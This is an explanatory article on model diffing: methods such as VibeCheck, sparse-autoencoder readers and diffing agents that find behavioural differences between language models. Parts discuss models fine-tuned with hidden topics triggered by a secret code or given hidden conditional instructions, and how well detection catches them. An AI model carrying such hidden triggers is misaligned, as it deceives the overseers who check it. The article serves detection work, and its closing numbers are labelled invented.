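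The method drops an axis if the judges barely agree on it or if neither model consistently ranks higher. A simple classifier then uses the scores on the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which answer. The method returns the misclassified pairs to GPT-4o to find further axes.

This classifier told Llama-3-70B's answers from those of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus in 69% of new pairs after one round and 80% after three. Ten axes that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any answers gave 72%. The mathematics result is more relevant to models with equal test scores, because Dunlap and colleagues kept only the problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-405B had solved. The axes still identified which model had written an answer 97% of the time. Llama put its steps under headings and explained them at length, while GPT-4o was briefer and used more notation.

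Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study, in which 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. They suspect that a GPT model may be poor at detecting a weakness of GPT models. They also warn that the judges are often wrong and that separate runs can give different axes.

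### One reader for both models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, have a third model read both models' answers. Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features attached to one of its layers. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on any token. For each feature i, they compute

dᵢ = share of the first model's answers with feature i − share of the second model's answers with feature i.

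A language model writes new labels for the features with the largest differences and summarises them in up to ten statements. A judge then checks the statements against the answers.

The same features describe both sets of answers, so the comparison doesn't mix in differences between two autoencoders. But a developer won't find a behaviour that the autoencoder has no feature for. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with descriptions for only 61,521 of its features, possibly because the company that released it had removed many related to harmful content.

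One study used an autoencoder to compare Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The autoencoder found larger differences than did two methods modelled on Dunlap and colleagues' earlier work, and those methods cost two to eight times as much.

The same tool also works on training data, and in one case it revealed a possible source of a model's habit. In a sample of the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, prompts with features for mathematics and lists tended to have answers with a feature for hope. The sample contained mathematics answers with the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned the sentence, while the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. Tulu 3 even used it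 on some programming questions, if they had several parts and involved a character. This worked because the two models had different fine-tuning data. A and B were trained on the same reviews, so the analysis would give identical results for both.

### Comparing the two methods for written answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested the reader method against a method adapted from VibeCheck. The adapted version works in four steps:

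1. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, turns each difference into an embedding, and clusters similar ones. "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" can then fall into the same cluster.
3. A language model summarises each cluster in one statement.
4. The program attributes the behaviour to the model named in most of the cluster's differences, and drops the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65%.

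They also changed the reader method so that the reader sees the prompt as well as the answer. "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

Both methods produced statements from 1,000 real chat prompts, and a judge tested the statements on 500 others. For each prompt, the judge decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. Kempf and colleagues define

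frequency = (prompts where the judge picks a model) / (all prompts),

accuracy = (prompts where it picks the predicted model) / (prompts where it picks a model).

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each statement was, from 1 to 5. The abstraction scale runs from 1 for a statement about a punctuation mark to 5 for one about a general way of reasoning.

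The methods compared three pairs of models: Qwen-2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice; Gemma-2-9b and a version trained to assume that the user is a woman; and two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On the fine-tuned models, both methods had average accuracies above 87%. For each measure, the table gives a comparison in which the methods' averages differed noticeably.

| Measure | Models | Adapted VibeCheck | Reader with autoencoder |
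|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Gemini releases | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| **Frequency** | Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| **Interestingness** | Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| **Abstraction** | Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |

The only difference between the two methods that appeared in every comparison was how abstract their findings were. For the newer Gemini release, the adapted VibeCheck reported that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the reader method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw those tables. Kempf and colleagues suggest using the autoencoder for such low-level details and language models for broader behaviour. Average interestingness was below 3 for both methods in every comparison, so a developer should expect many dull findings.

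Frequency and accuracy should be considered separately, because a score that combines them can rank a rare, dangerous behaviour far below a common, harmless one. An earlier kind of score combines them as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). For the fine-tuned Qwen model, the statement that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts), so its combined score is 0.03. The statement that the model gives shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, so its combined score is 0.73.

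Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge and also helped to write the statements for both methods, so it might have accepted its own mistakes. Simple counts support some findings. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, and the share of Gemini answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between releases. Less concrete behaviour is harder to check. For example, the judge labelled one travel article as assuming a female reader but not another, although both contained nearly the same advice about modest dress "especially for women".

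### When the prompts never reveal the difference

Neither method found that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumes its user is a woman. The model does so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 chat prompts were well suited to showing this assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers from each model to each of these 57 prompts. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them, so the answers hardly contained a pattern for the methods to find.

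Token probabilities may contain more information than finished answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) argues that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. But when Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens whose probabilities differed most between the two Gemini releases, they mainly found formatting, such as headings in one release and bold text in the other.

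The alternative is to choose better prompts. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind presented diffing agents, language models that write their own prompts to find differences between two models. For at most ten turns, an agent sends messages to both models, reads up to five answers from each, and decides what to ask next. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. At the end it reports one difference or none. The researchers ran 50 agents on each pair of models, each with a different starting prompt.

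Some findings were too specific for anyone to have thought of testing for them in advance. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both gender and name. Gemini 3 Flash also met exact word counts that Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed.

An agent could also invent differences, so the researchers gave it two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. They then gave one copy a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. One agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters, which is nearly the same rule. But the agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. When the condition was a spelling mistake, which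 none of the 50 starting prompts contained, one agent missed the instruction and reported an unrelated difference in how the models named themselves.

Comparing two models helped with subtle changes. When the researchers made a model about 10% wordier or changed how it indented Python code, agents that saw both models nearly always did better than agents that saw only one. An unusual indentation is hard to notice without the normal version beside it.

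The agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender. They correctly reported that its answers were shorter and less structured. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the test model's side effects, which were more noticeable than its intended behaviour. That is fair, but a question about wedding clothes would have revealed the assumption. Agents reduce the dependence on a fixed set of prompts, but they still find only the differences that their own questions reveal.

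### Training a model to report its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) take a different approach, Diff Interpretation Tuning, in which the fine-tuned model describes how it has changed. This requires access to the model's weights. They fine-tuned thousands of versions of one base model, each with its own hidden topic. One version, for example, brought up basketball only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be added to any of these versions. With the adapter added, the model should name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

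Another adapter, built in the same way for versions trained on news stories, had to state the headline behind the stories. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 100 new versions of each kind. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| **Adapter for topics** | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| **Adapter for news** | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| **No adapter** | 1.21 | 1.00 |

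The topic adapter found behaviour that ordinary questions did not reveal. Asking each model 20 questions without the secret code scored only 1.38. But neither adapter worked for the other kind of fine-tuning, so a developer has to know roughly what kind of change to expect. An adapter also works only on versions of the base model it was made for, so another base model would need its own adapter and thousands of new fine-tuned versions to train it on.

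Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. The adapters got none of the 100 test cases right for any of the five base models. The researchers speculate that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be harder than finding the behaviour itself.

For A and B, only that harder problem matters, because a developer already knows that they disagree and wants to know on which reviews. A and B share a base model, but even if both could write answers, an adapter like these would probably produce the same description for each, that the model had learned to classify reviews. Training an adapter to describe differences between seeds would require thousands of pairs of models whose differences someone had already described correctly.

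### A description of A and B

A and B output only labels rather than written answers, but a language model can describe the reviews on which they disagree. A fair test of the description needs reviews that weren't used to produce it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) splits its data this way for generated answers. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, and a statistical test then checks the proposal on answers to other prompts. All answers to one prompt stay on the same side of the split. The developer should likewise keep near-identical reviews together.

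Suppose the developer sets aside half of the test reviews, 300 disputed and 4,700 agreed. A language model reads samples of both kinds from the other half, with the labels from A and B, and proposes this description: "The review opens with a complaint and ends with praise. A calls it positive and B calls it negative." A judge that sees neither model's labels then marks the held-out reviews that open with a complaint and end with praise. These results are invented:

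| Labels | Held-out reviews | Complaint first, praise last |
|---|---|---|
| **A positive, B negative** | 150 | 51 |
| **A negative, B positive** | 150 | 9 |
| **Both positive** | 2,350 | 100 |
| **Both negative** | 2,350 | 88 |

The description fits 20% of the disputed reviews but only 4% of the agreed ones. Of the 60 disputed reviews it fits, 51 go in the predicted direction. If each direction were equally likely, 51 or more would do so by chance about once in 65 million tries, so the result would still be statistically significant even if the language model had proposed 20 descriptions and only this one had passed.

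The description is still a poor rule for predicting B's label from A's. Of the 151 reviews of this kind that A calls positive, B calls 51 negative, or 34%. That is far above the 6% for all reviews that A calls positive, but it is less than half. Predicting "negative" for all 151 would fix 51 of the errors made by copying A but add 100 new ones, so accuracy would fall from 94% to 93%. The developer should therefore report that reviews fitting the description have a higher chance of disagreement, and state that it covers only 51 of the 300 disputes. Other descriptions may cover more of them, and some disputes may follow no pattern that anyone can put into words.

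To measure how readily the language model invents patterns, the developer can give it two random sets of reviews on which the models agree and tell it that they disagree on one set. It will probably still describe a difference between the sets. If such descriptions often pass the held-out test, the test is too lenient or similar reviews appear on both sides of the split.

To test whether the order of complaint and praise causes the disagreement, the developer can move the praise to the front of the 51 reviews, without otherwise changing the wording, and rerun both models. If A now labels 36 of them negative and B still labels nearly all of them negative, then A's positive label usually depended on the praise coming last. A description of the outputs cannot explain why training with one seed produced this pattern and training with another did not.
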